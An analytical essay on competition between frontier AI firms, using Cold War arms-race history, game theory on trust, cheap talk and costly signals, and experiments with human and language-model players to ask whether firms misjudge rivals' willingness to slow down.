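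Both sides kept secrets. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev hid how small his missile force was by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The Americans classified their correction above Top Secret, and Belfield argues that this helped keep the myth alive, though a US official revealed the main point in a speech that October.

It is less clear that the Soviets had been holding back. Ellsberg took their small force as evidence that they were not bent on world conquest. But in the September estimate, the agencies judged that the Soviets had probably decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs and wait for a better design. The agencies still thought Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practical, and estimated that they already had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

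The Americans had therefore misjudged what the Soviets had built, though they may have been right about Soviet intentions. An AI firm may likewise discover that its rival is a year behind without learning whether the rival would slow down if it caught up.

The correction did not end the American build-up either. In his 1967 speech McNamara listed 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

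### The fear of a German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year. Many of its scientists, especially Jewish refugees from Europe, joined because they believed they were racing Hitler.

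Germany dropped out in June 1942, six months before the Americans achieved their first nuclear chain reaction. Belfield gives three reasons. German officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. They needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the programme, could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

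The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb project to deter, and he resigned. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, he was the only scientist who resigned for that reason, and the authorities threatened to deport him if he revealed it. His colleagues might have stayed even if he had told them, because by then they had spent years on the work and the war with Japan was still going on.

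Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. A reader of the essay objected that this judgment relies on hindsight, and that with so much at stake, the scientists were right to act on what they knew. Belfield agrees that they were arguably right at the start, but says the lesson is about what happened once better information was available. This distinction seems right. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly would have been catastrophic. The race continued even though the original reason for it had gone by late 1944.

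The German case is a poor match for an assurance game, though. Hitler gave up the bomb for practical reasons, not because he wanted mutual restraint. With more time and uranium, Germany might well have built one, so the Americans had good reason to distrust it even though they misjudged what it was doing.

### Whether fear of the rival drove the Cold War arms race

These cases all involve overestimates because Belfield chose them as cautionary tales, not as a sample of arms races. The essay also mentions an underestimate. The United States expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one four years after the war.

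Underestimates became normal soon after the missile gap. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, examined 51 predictions about Soviet offensive forces that two US defence secretaries had presented to Congress. He counted only predictions about deployments that the Soviets had not yet visibly begun, since those left the most room for prejudice. In 49 cases, the Soviets eventually deployed more than the middle of the predicted range, and in 42 they exceeded its top. On average, the number of missiles grew by at least twice as much as predicted. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a later history, also describes estimates in the 1960s as generally too low.

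Wohlstetter also denied that an overestimate must lead to an overreaction. McNamara decided against a thick missile defence of American cities because he expected Soviet offensive forces to keep growing, so in that case fear of the rival led to less building. By the main measures, American strategic forces and budgets had been shrinking since the mid-1950s, so Wohlstetter thought "race" was the wrong word.

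Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. They quote Defense Secretary Harold Brown's 1979 remark that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". On this view, the Soviet Union raced regardless of what the United States did. They were writing to defend American nuclear modernisation against its critics. They accept that the two sides influenced each other, and they also quote a more even-handed Pentagon history from 1981, which found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about either action-reaction cycles or inexorable Soviet designs.

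Brown's remark does not show what the Soviets wanted, because a frightened state that is far behind would also keep building while its rival cut back. Still, these studies weaken the idea that pessimistic estimates of a rival are the main cause of arms races. Trachtenberg and colleagues cite a 1995 study that attributed the size of the Soviet build-up mainly to the needs of the Soviet arms industry. If AI firms race mainly to win customers and satisfy investors, more accurate estimates of each other's progress would not slow them much.

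### An experimental race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of online participants played rival companies. In each round, both chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. This risk increased with how often the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

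The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Their preregistered predictions failed. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those who faced 60 per cent, and both groups played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either. A group that faced a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

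In a further exploratory analysis, they found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest versions of the main analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 1.8 or 1.9 for a player who had just played Safe. But in another model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the factor was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

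The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both had played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two fullest models. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were less likely to play Unsafe again.

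The experiment does not test an assurance game, because Unsafe play earns more points in every round whatever the rival does. It earns 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. A player who copied a rival's Unsafe move may have been trying to keep up, without having lost trust.

The race as a whole looks more like an assurance game if each player must choose once between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. The expected payoffs then give a belief threshold of about 68 per cent when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only about 3 per cent when it is 90 per cent. If players had thought this way, those in the 90 per cent group should have been much more careful, but they were not. Real players, however, could change course at any time, and they could beat a rival who always played Safe by making a single early Unsafe move, which carried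 little risk.

The experiment does not test secrecy either. Each player could see the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk, which is far more than AI firms know about each other. Setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could harm every firm.

### The same race between language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the race. People played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33.

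OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, the closest to the human average, but nothing about the race predicted its choices well, whereas people's choices were best predicted by their rival's previous move. Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe much less often than people but, like them, responded mainly to its rival's last move. A player's average rate of unsafe play is therefore a poor guide to whether it would return a rival's restraint.

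Some models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail in only one model, the small and older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent of the time.

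## How talk of a race changes what firms expect

The players in these experiments learned about their contest from its rules. Leaders of frontier AI firms also hear politicians, investors, journalists and each other describe their contest, usually as a race. Such talk can affect a firm's choice in three ways. The firm may expect less restraint from its rivals, it may put a higher value on winning, and it or its government may stop considering policies that would slow everyone down. Only the first effect can make a firm misjudge a rival, and only if the rival is more willing to hold back than the talk suggests.

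### Three effects of the word

Suppose firm A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that firm B will hold back. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, A's belief threshold is two-thirds, so A holds back too. If constant talk of a race lowers A's estimate to 60 per cent, A races. The talk could also lead A to race without changing its estimate of B. If it convinced A that racing alone was worth 3.5 instead of 3, A's threshold would rise to 80 per cent, which is above its estimate of 75 per cent.

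Calling AI development a race also implies a finish line. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, and an article in Lawfare argues that AI has no such endpoint. Belief in an endpoint matters because restraint is easier to sustain when firms expect to meet again. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, an even chance of another round gave the conditional policy a threshold of two-thirds. If the firms thought the chance was only 40 per cent, the threshold would rise to 86 per cent. If they put it below one-third, there would be no threshold and both would race.

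Governments could penalise racing, but may be reluctant to if they think they are in a race themselves. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. The campaign may therefore have made little difference.

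Companies use talk of a race to argue for opposing policies. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Anthropic has cited competition with China as a reason to restrict exports of advanced chips, while the chipmaker Nvidia has argued that America wins by sharing its technology.

### The critique of race rhetoric

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separated the dangers of race rhetoric, which exist even if nobody is racing, from the dangers of a real race and of somebody winning it. They feared that people who saw AI as a winner-takes-all contest would cut corners on safety, and that the rhetoric could start a real race. They thought the competition was real, though. Research groups were already competing for scarce talent, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the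 world in AI.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues add that some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

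China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that researchers still move between leading labs and countries, and that developers still publish many frontier models for anyone to download, which they would be unlikely to do in an all-out race.

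This is good evidence that China had not publicly launched a crash programme, but weaker evidence of what China wants. A secret programme might leave few traces, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. Labs that hold back because they lack chips may race once they get them.

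### From states to firms

A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race between the two countries a fiction, but says that companies, most of them American, really are racing to AGI. The critique does not suggest that American firms have misread each other. If companies are racing, a firm that expects its American competitors to race is right about what they will do, though it may still be wrong about what they would prefer.

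A mistake about China could still keep American firms racing. Suppose a firm is 90 per cent sure that its main American rival would join a slowdown, but only 30 per cent sure that Chinese developers would. If it needs both to join and treats their decisions as independent, it is only 27 per cent sure that both would. If the correct figure for the Chinese developers were 80 per cent, the firm could be 72 per cent sure, which is just above a two-thirds threshold. Two firms that trusted each other could therefore race because both were wrong about a third party. Amodei's remarks at Davos fit this pattern if he was too pessimistic about China, but the evidence on Chinese spending does not show that he was.

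### The self-fulfilling prophecy

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay of the same name. In his main example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank cannot pay its depositors, so they all rush to withdraw their money. Since no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, the bank fails. The rumour was false when it started, but people made it true by acting on it. Merton observed that those who believed the rumour can then point to the failure as proof that they were right from the beginning.

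Among AI firms, the equivalent rumour is that rivals will race. Suppose B needs to be two-thirds sure that A will hold back before it will do the same. B is 80 per cent sure, so it holds back. A then hears that everyone is racing, believes it and speeds up. B's confidence that A will hold back drops to 30 per cent, so B starts to race, as A expected. If A thinks B would rather race alone than have both firms hold back, A is still wrong, but B's behaviour seems to confirm that belief.

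This can happen only if the rival would otherwise have held back, and a preference for mutual restraint doesn't guarantee that. If B had started out only 50 per cent sure that A would hold back, or were an unconditional racer, it would have raced anyway and A's prediction would have been correct from the start. If B's threshold were 25 per cent, B would keep holding back even after A sped up, and A's prediction would be wrong.

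People who favour racing often deny that this condition holds. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, they commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no country is certain to race, and that racing may convince a rival that mutual restraint is impossible. Rendall and colleagues likewise think China could feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. The direct evidence for this is thin. Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the US government published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

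The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a closer parallel among firms. *The New York Times* reported the following February that OpenAI had rushed the release partly because some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Anthropic and Google already had chatbots. Anthropic had chosen not to release its chatbot, and Google's leaders told staff that December that moving too fast could damage the company's reputation. Both firms had released chatbots by the end of March 2023, but they might have done so soon anyway. ChatGPT's popularity also showed how large the market was, so they may have moved because they saw more to gain, without changing their view of OpenAI's intentions.

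### How an outsider can start a race

A third party can trigger a race just by making a public statement. Baliga and Sjöström prove this in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* by adding a provocateur to their model of two wary players. If the players are firms A and B, the provocateur benefits when A races and wants B to hold back, and everyone knows this. The provocateur also knows A's cost of racing, but B does not. Before the firms choose whether to race, the provocateur either makes an inflammatory public statement or stays quiet.

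The provocateur's motive is obvious, but the firms still respond because B can learn something from when the provocateur speaks. A provocation would alarm B for no benefit if A were going to race anyway or were too reluctant to be provoked. The provocateur therefore speaks only when A would otherwise hold back but will race if it expects B to. When B hears the provocation, it concludes that A is about to race, so B races too unless it is a firm that never races. A expects this and races in response. Both are right about what the other will do, so neither can safely ignore the provocation alone.

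A provocateur can make a race much more likely. In the earlier example with costs from 0 to 8, each firm raced in 6.25 per cent of cases, so both raced in only about one case in 250. When a provocateur is added to that example, it provokes in about 32 per cent of cases. A then always races and B races 62.5 per cent of the time, so both firms race in about one case in five overall.

The provocateur's silence also does some harm. The provocateur stays quiet when A is sure to race, so B is more suspicious when it hears nothing and races in about 10 per cent of those cases. These results all depend on fear making the firms more aggressive. In a game of chicken, where fear makes players back down, Baliga and Sjöström find that a provocateur has no influence.

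An investor in A or a member of its board could play this part among AI firms, since they would profit if A got ahead and might know how hesitant its leaders were. A chipmaker that sells to both firms fits less well because it would want both to race. It would make alarming statements however hesitant A's leaders were, so B would learn nothing about A from those statements.

Transformer names several people who promoted the race with China and stood to gain from it. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the military contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2024 that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon afterwards launched a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. But they addressed the government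 and the public about China, and gave much the same warning throughout, whereas Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur speaks selectively. Transformer gives no example of such a statement changing how fast a firm developed AI.

Firms may also mislead each other by accident when they lobby. OpenAI invoked competition with China in every proposal it sent the Trump administration for the AI Action Plan. Rivals that read these proposals might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that OpenAI would never slow down, since lobbying is a poor guide to a firm's beliefs. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

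### Experiments on naming a game

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) tested whether a game's name alone can change how people play it. Stanford students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. The experimenters told some of them that it was the "Wall Street Game" and others that it was the "Community Game", with the same rules and payoffs. About one-third cooperated in the first round of the Wall Street Game, compared with about two-thirds in the Community Game.

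Dormitory advisers had picked the students they thought most likely to cooperate or to defect. Their picks did not predict who would cooperate, and they expected the game's name to matter much less than it did. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, had similar results. People who know a player well may therefore put too much weight on character and too little on how the player understands the situation. AI executives could make the same mistake about former colleagues who now run rival firms.

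The name could have worked by making people want to cooperate or by making them expect others to cooperate. *Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar, 2012) tried to find out which. It also found more cooperation in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game", but the difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own choice, and when the players moved in turn. If the word "community" had simply made people kinder, it should have mattered in those versions too. The paper concludes that the names changed what players believed about each other. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2011) measured such beliefs directly in a game about contributing to a common fund. The wording affected what people expected others to give and what they thought others expected of them.

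These results support the idea that race talk can lower a firm's confidence that its rivals will cooperate. The expectations were also self-fulfilling, since players who expected less cooperation in the Wall Street Game were right. Someone who needed to be at least half sure that a partner would cooperate would have had good reason to defect in the Wall Street Game and cooperate when the game had the other name. But neither game was called a race, the stakes were small, and the players knew far less about each other than AI firms do.

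### Whether dropping the word would help

Firms may talk about a race because they are in one. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and even Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks American companies are racing each other. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) grants that it sounds odd to deny there is a race when the people involved say they are racing and are visibly going fast, but she argues that going fast may not be in even their selfish interest. A firm could accept this claim about payoffs without changing its opinion of any rival.

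Replacing the word "race" would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, and in an assurance game it would matter only to a firm whose confidence in its rival was close to its threshold. If that threshold were between 60 and 70 per cent, calmer language that raised confidence by ten percentage points would change the choice of a firm that started at 60 per cent but not one that started at 30. Firms can also judge each other by their releases, hiring and spending, so the word probably has most influence on their beliefs about what they cannot see, such as a rival's private plans for a slowdown.

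Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration. Merton doubted that correcting people's beliefs was enough to stop self-fulfilling prophecies, and he credited deposit insurance and other banking laws with making bank failures rare. An insured depositor has little reason to join a run, even if the rumour about the bank is true. The equivalent for AI firms would be to reduce what a firm loses by holding back alone, so that it could hold back without being as sure that its rivals would too.

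## Whether words and costly gestures can restore trust

A firm that would slow down if its rivals did could tell them so. Such a message is cheap talk, meaning that it binds nobody and sending it does not directly change any firm's payoff. If two firms with assurance-game payoffs both promised restraint and believed each other, each would get 4 instead of 2. But a firm that planned to race could make the same promise.

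### Why a promise may reveal nothing

The game theorist Robert Aumann explained in 1990 why a promise may fail to build trust in an assurance game. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, firm A does better when firm B holds back, whatever A does itself. If A holds back, it gets 4 instead of 0, and if A races, it gets 3 instead of 2. A therefore has a reason to promise restraint to encourage B to hold back, even if A has already decided to race. As a result, B learns nothing from the promise. Even if A would prefer mutual restraint, it will race to protect itself if it doubts that B will believe the promise, and it loses nothing by making the promise first.

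Economists have disputed this. Khan's *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict* (2017) describes a reply by Farrell and Rabin, who argued in 1996 that a message can commit its sender if the sender has a reason to carry it out once the receiver believes it. A's promise passes this test, because if B believes it and holds back, A gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. But B still needs a reason to believe the promise.

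Aumann's objection would not apply if a racing firm wanted its rival to race too. If racing alone were worth 1 instead of 3, only a firm that meant to hold back would want B to hold back, so B could trust its promise. It is hard to see why an AI firm would have these preferences.

### Who says Hawk and who says Dove

Baliga and Sjöström found a way round the objection, using their model of two wary players. As before, *c* is a firm's cost of racing, *m* its gain from racing alone and *d* its loss from holding back alone. In the example where *d* is 5 and *c* runs from 0 to 4, every firm races, however small *m* is. They then let both firms publicly announce either "Dove" (conciliatory) or "Hawk" (aggressive) at the same moment, before either decides whether to race.

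An arrangement in which reluctant firms say Dove and keener firms say Hawk doesn't work. A firm that heard Hawk would tend to race in self-defence, so keen firms would prefer to say Dove too. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if firms did split this way, all of them would race whatever anyone said.

The solution divides firms into three groups by their cost of racing. Very tough firms have the lowest costs and include all the unconditional racers, fairly tough firms have slightly higher costs, and peaceable firms have the highest. Fairly tough firms say Hawk, while very tough and peaceable firms both say Dove. The table shows the outcomes.

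| Messages | What the firms learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Both say Hawk | Neither is an unconditional racer | Both hold back |
| One says Hawk, the other Dove | One is fairly tough and the other is not | Both race |
| Both say Dove | Each rival is either peaceable or very tough | Peaceable firms hold back and very tough firms race |

Two firms can hold back after threatening each other because a firm determined to race whatever its rival did would have said "Dove". Each firm can therefore infer from the other's threat that its rival is not determined to race.

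A very tough firm says Dove because that gives it the best chance of getting its rival to hold back. Peaceable firms say Dove because Hawk would draw them into more races, which they want to avoid. A fairly tough firm cares most about matching its rival, since it dislikes both being left behind and racing unnecessarily. It says Hawk because it then always knows what its rival will do, even though it faces more races. If it said Dove, it couldn't be sure what a rival that also said Dove would do.

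By saying Hawk, the fairly tough firms also make it safer for peaceable firms to trust each other. Suppose *m* is 0.02, so that only one type in 200 is an unconditional racer. Baliga and Sjöström's equations then put about 11 per cent of types in the very tough group, 4 per cent in the fairly tough group and 85 per cent in the peaceable group. A firm with a cost of 0.6 is one of the peaceable firms least reluctant to race. After both firms say Dove, it sees an 11 per cent chance that its rival is very tough. Its expected loss is about 0.57 if it holds back and about 0.58 if it races, so it holds back.

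If the fairly tough firms had also said Dove, they would have raced at that level of risk. The chance of meeting a racer would then have been 15 per cent, enough to make the firm with a cost of 0.6 race too. Fear would then have spread to every other firm.

### How much talk can achieve

Baliga and Sjöström proved that for any probability below 1, if *m* is small enough, there is an equilibrium with messages in which both firms hold back with at least that probability. The next table gives the results of their equations for three values of *m*, with the same *d* and range of costs as before.

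| Gain from racing alone (*m*) | Share of unconditional racers | Both hold back without messages | Both hold back with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | Never | 44% of pairs |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | Never | 73% of pairs |
| 0.002 | 0.05% | Never | 90% of pairs |

Talk greatly raises the chance of restraint in all three cases, but restraint is nearly certain only when the gain from racing alone is tiny. If *m* is above about 0.3, no division into three groups satisfies the equations, so this arrangement cannot hold. A market in which the first firm to reach a capability captures most of the customers would probably be well outside the favourable range.

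There will always be some firms that say Dove and then race. When *m* is 0.02, more than nine in ten of these firms are conditional restrainers. They would have kept their word if they had been sure their rival would hold back, but they need more assurance than they get from both firms saying Dove.

The arrangement is also fragile. When *m* is 0.02, a fairly tough firm never gains more than about 0.006 by saying Hawk instead of Dove, compared with a loss of 5 from being left behind. A chief executive who announced that the firm was ready to race would probably face criticism from employees and regulators, and even a little criticism would outweigh the gain. If fairly tough firms switched to saying Dove, peaceable firms could no longer rely on the message. Another equilibrium also always exists, in which every firm ignores what the others say.

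In a prisoner's dilemma, where every firm's cost is below *m*, talk achieves nothing. The fairly tough firms were willing to say Hawk because they had a use for information about their rival's plans, and here no firm does. A firm might still promise restraint to try to get its rival to hold back, but no promise could change what the rival does.

### Experiments with messages

Khan tested the model on 160 people at the University of Birmingham, who each played once, for money, in anonymous pairs. Each player had a 10 per cent chance of being an unconditional racer, a 40 per cent chance of being a conditional restrainer who needed a lot of reassurance, and a 50 per cent chance of being a conditional restrainer who needed much less. The players knew these odds but not their partner's type. The instructions called the choices Option X and Option Y, so nobody was told that the game was about arms.

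In one version of the game, the most reluctant players could hold back without contradicting the theory. In the other, Khan lowered these players' cost of racing so that the theory predicted everyone would race. Half the players in each version could first exchange free-form written messages with their partner. The table shows how many raced.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Theory allows some restraint | 22 of 40 (55%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
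| Theory predicts that all race | 26 of 40 (65%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |

The messages had a very large effect, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Khan suggests that players may not have followed the long chain of reasoning about each other's fears that the prediction depends on. The payoffs could also explain this result. If everyone in the first two groups raced, half of all players would race, and the most reluctant players would then earn the same on average from either choice. In theory, they therefore had only a weak reason to race.

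Messages worked better than the theory can explain. The players who needed a lot of reassurance earned only five pence more from mutual restraint than from racing alone, and lost almost £3 if they held back while their partner raced. To maximise their earnings, they should have held back only if they were about 98 per cent sure their partner would too. Yet only three people in each group of 40 raced, fewer than the number expected to race whatever their partner did. Many players must have held back for reasons other than money, perhaps because they disliked breaking a promise.

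This result is more encouraging about people than about firms. An unconditional racer in the experiment gave up only £1 by holding back when their partner also held back. An AI firm might give up billions, and it answers to investors who made no promise. The experiment also doesn't show that the Hawk and Dove mechanism was responsible, because players could write whatever they liked.

Other experiments that Khan reviews have had mixed results. Charness found in 2000 that players in a stag hunt coordinated on the better outcome when one of them sent a message before choosing, but not when no messages were sent. Players behaved differently when the sender chose first and then sent the message. This fits Aumann's reasoning, because a sender who has already chosen can use the message only to influence the other player. A firm that schedules its next training run before calling for restraint is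 in a similar position.

Clark and colleagues (2001) tested Aumann's objection directly. As the objection implies, agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate whatever they did themselves. But even when players had an incentive to be truthful, informative messages did not always lead them to the best outcome. McDaniel (2011) studied a game in which only one player knew the payoffs, and found that messages benefited that player only when cooperation carried little risk.

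Khan also tested whether a third party could provoke people into racing, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model of a provocateur. In some versions more people raced after hearing a third party's recommendation, but none of the differences were statistically significant. The players may have ignored advice from someone who was not playing.

### When a costly gesture is convincing

A firm that can't convince its rivals with words can try to reassure them by giving something up. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) analyses costly signals, which are acts that reveal a player's intentions because a player with other intentions would be unwilling to do them. Its main result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players.

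A gesture's high cost is not enough to show that a firm would hold back if its rival did. Suppose two firms are racing and get 2 each, and A is considering a gesture that has a probability *q* of persuading B to hold back. If A is a conditional restrainer, success would raise its payoff from 2 to 4, so the gesture is worth up to 2*q* to A. If A is an unconditional racer that gets 5 from racing alone, success would raise its payoff from 2 to 5, so the gesture is worth up to 3*q*. An unconditional racer would therefore accept any cost that a conditional restrainer would.

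The gesture is informative only if it costs a conditional restrainer less than 2*q* and an unconditional racer more than 3*q*. It must therefore cost the racer, which would exploit its rival, more than one and a half times what it costs the restrainer.

Delaying a model might meet this condition. Suppose A has a finished model and announces that it will delay release by some months for extra safety tests. Each month of delay lowers A's payoff by 0.1 if A is a conditional restrainer, because the value it places on the tests offsets some of the lost sales. The monthly loss is 0.2 if A is an unconditional racer, because it cares more about its lead and less about the tests. Suppose also that the delay has an even chance of persuading B.

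A conditional restrainer would then accept a delay of up to ten months, and an unconditional racer up to seven and a half. If A delays by nine months, B can conclude that A is a conditional restrainer. B would learn nothing from a six-month delay, because either kind of firm might choose it. Neither kind would delay for a year. If each month of delay reduced an unconditional racer's payoff by only 0.14, no delay would let B tell the two kinds apart.

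B also has to know roughly how much A loses by delaying, which may be difficult. A firm whose model isn't ready loses little by announcing a delay. B learns little from a pause if the firm needed it anyway, as OpenAI did after its security failure in 2026.

Other people's reactions can make an announcement more convincing. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* examines cases where a leader says they will cooperate and businesses are ready to make expensive changes in response. A leader who secretly plans to defect may not want those businesses to waste money, so a simple statement can be credible. Similarly, when a firm announces a delay, customers may buy from someone else and investors may revise their plans. If the firm was lying, it would have misled people whose goodwill it needs. The paper adds that market imperfections can prevent leaders' preferences from becoming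 fully clear.

### Starting with a smaller step

An unconditional racer also loses something by pretending to be cooperative if it has to pass up a chance to exploit its rival. Suppose two firms will each develop two models, one after the other, and the first model accounts for 60 per cent of what is at stake. Each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is a conditional restrainer. If a firm needs to put that chance at two-thirds or more before it will hold back, neither would do so if it had to make a single choice for both models.

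But they can use the first model as a test. A conditional restrainer expects a payoff of 2.4 if it holds back on the first model, and on the second only if its rival also held back on the first. It expects 2.3 if it races from the start. An unconditional racer expects 2.6 if it pretends to cooperate on the first model and races on the second, but 2.9 if it races from the start. Each firm's choice on the first model therefore shows which kind it is, and two conditional restrainers can both hold back on the second.

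The first step works only if the first model accounts for between half and two-thirds of what is at stake. If it accounted for less, an unconditional racer would pretend to cooperate on it, and if it accounted for more, a conditional restrainer would not take the risk.

The firms also need some trust to begin with. If each puts the chance that the other is a conditional restrainer below about 29 per cent, no first step of any size will work with these payoffs. Firms that badly misjudge each other may therefore be unable to correct their mistake this way.

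*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tests Kydd's model against two rival views in laboratory experiments. One holds that states have to assume the worst about each other, so even states that mean no harm end up in conflict. The other holds that well-intentioned states should always be able to find a gesture that is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. The experiments strongly supported the direction of the effects that Kydd's model predicts. This is evidence against the view that gestures are useless, but it doesn't mean that well-intentioned players can always find one that works.

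Bargaining can also make reassurance harder. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) distinguishes attempts to show that two sides' goals are compatible from attempts to win concessions by pressure. AI firms that discussed a joint slowdown might do both at once. A firm would need to show how much it wanted restraint to reassure its rivals, but it might pretend to be willing to keep racing to get good terms, such as an exemption for its next model.

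### Plous's experiment with opening concessions

In 1987, Plous tested whether one side could end an arms race by making the first concessions. Participants played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma. In each game, Plous compared two strategies. Under "Status Quo", the other side matched the participant's choices, while under "Disarmament Initiatives", it cooperated unconditionally for a period before it began matching them.

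Status Quo kept participants' behaviour, attitudes and emotions competitive in both games. This makes sense even for participants who wanted mutual restraint, because if they armed out of fear, the other side matched them, which seemed to confirm the fear. Disarmament Initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma, where opening concessions contradicted participants' mistaken belief that the other side wanted to arm alone, than in the prisoner's dilemma, where concessions gave participants a chance to exploit a cooperative opponent.

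The result suggests that AI firms would be unwise to rely on matching their rivals. When every firm is already racing, conditional promises such as Anthropic's work much like Status Quo, because each firm is ready to restrain itself if others do, but none goes first.

The participants had held their mistaken beliefs only briefly and had not built careers or companies on them. Real leaders may be harder to persuade, especially hawkish ones like those in Yarhi-Milo's research, who tended to discount even costly reassurance.

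In his 1993 article, Plous proposed that a superpower should make a clear series of initiatives with a time limit, which caps the loss if the rival doesn't respond. Suppose two firms, A and B, expect to race for another 24 months, with a payoff of 2 a month each. A could hold back alone for a limited time, getting nothing while it did. If B responded, both would get 4 a month from then on, and if not, A would go back to racing. If A saw a one-in-four chance of a response, an initiative of less than 4.8 months would be worth trying. This assumes that A can catch up afterwards. If B might gain a permanent lead while A held back, the time limit would offer much less protection.

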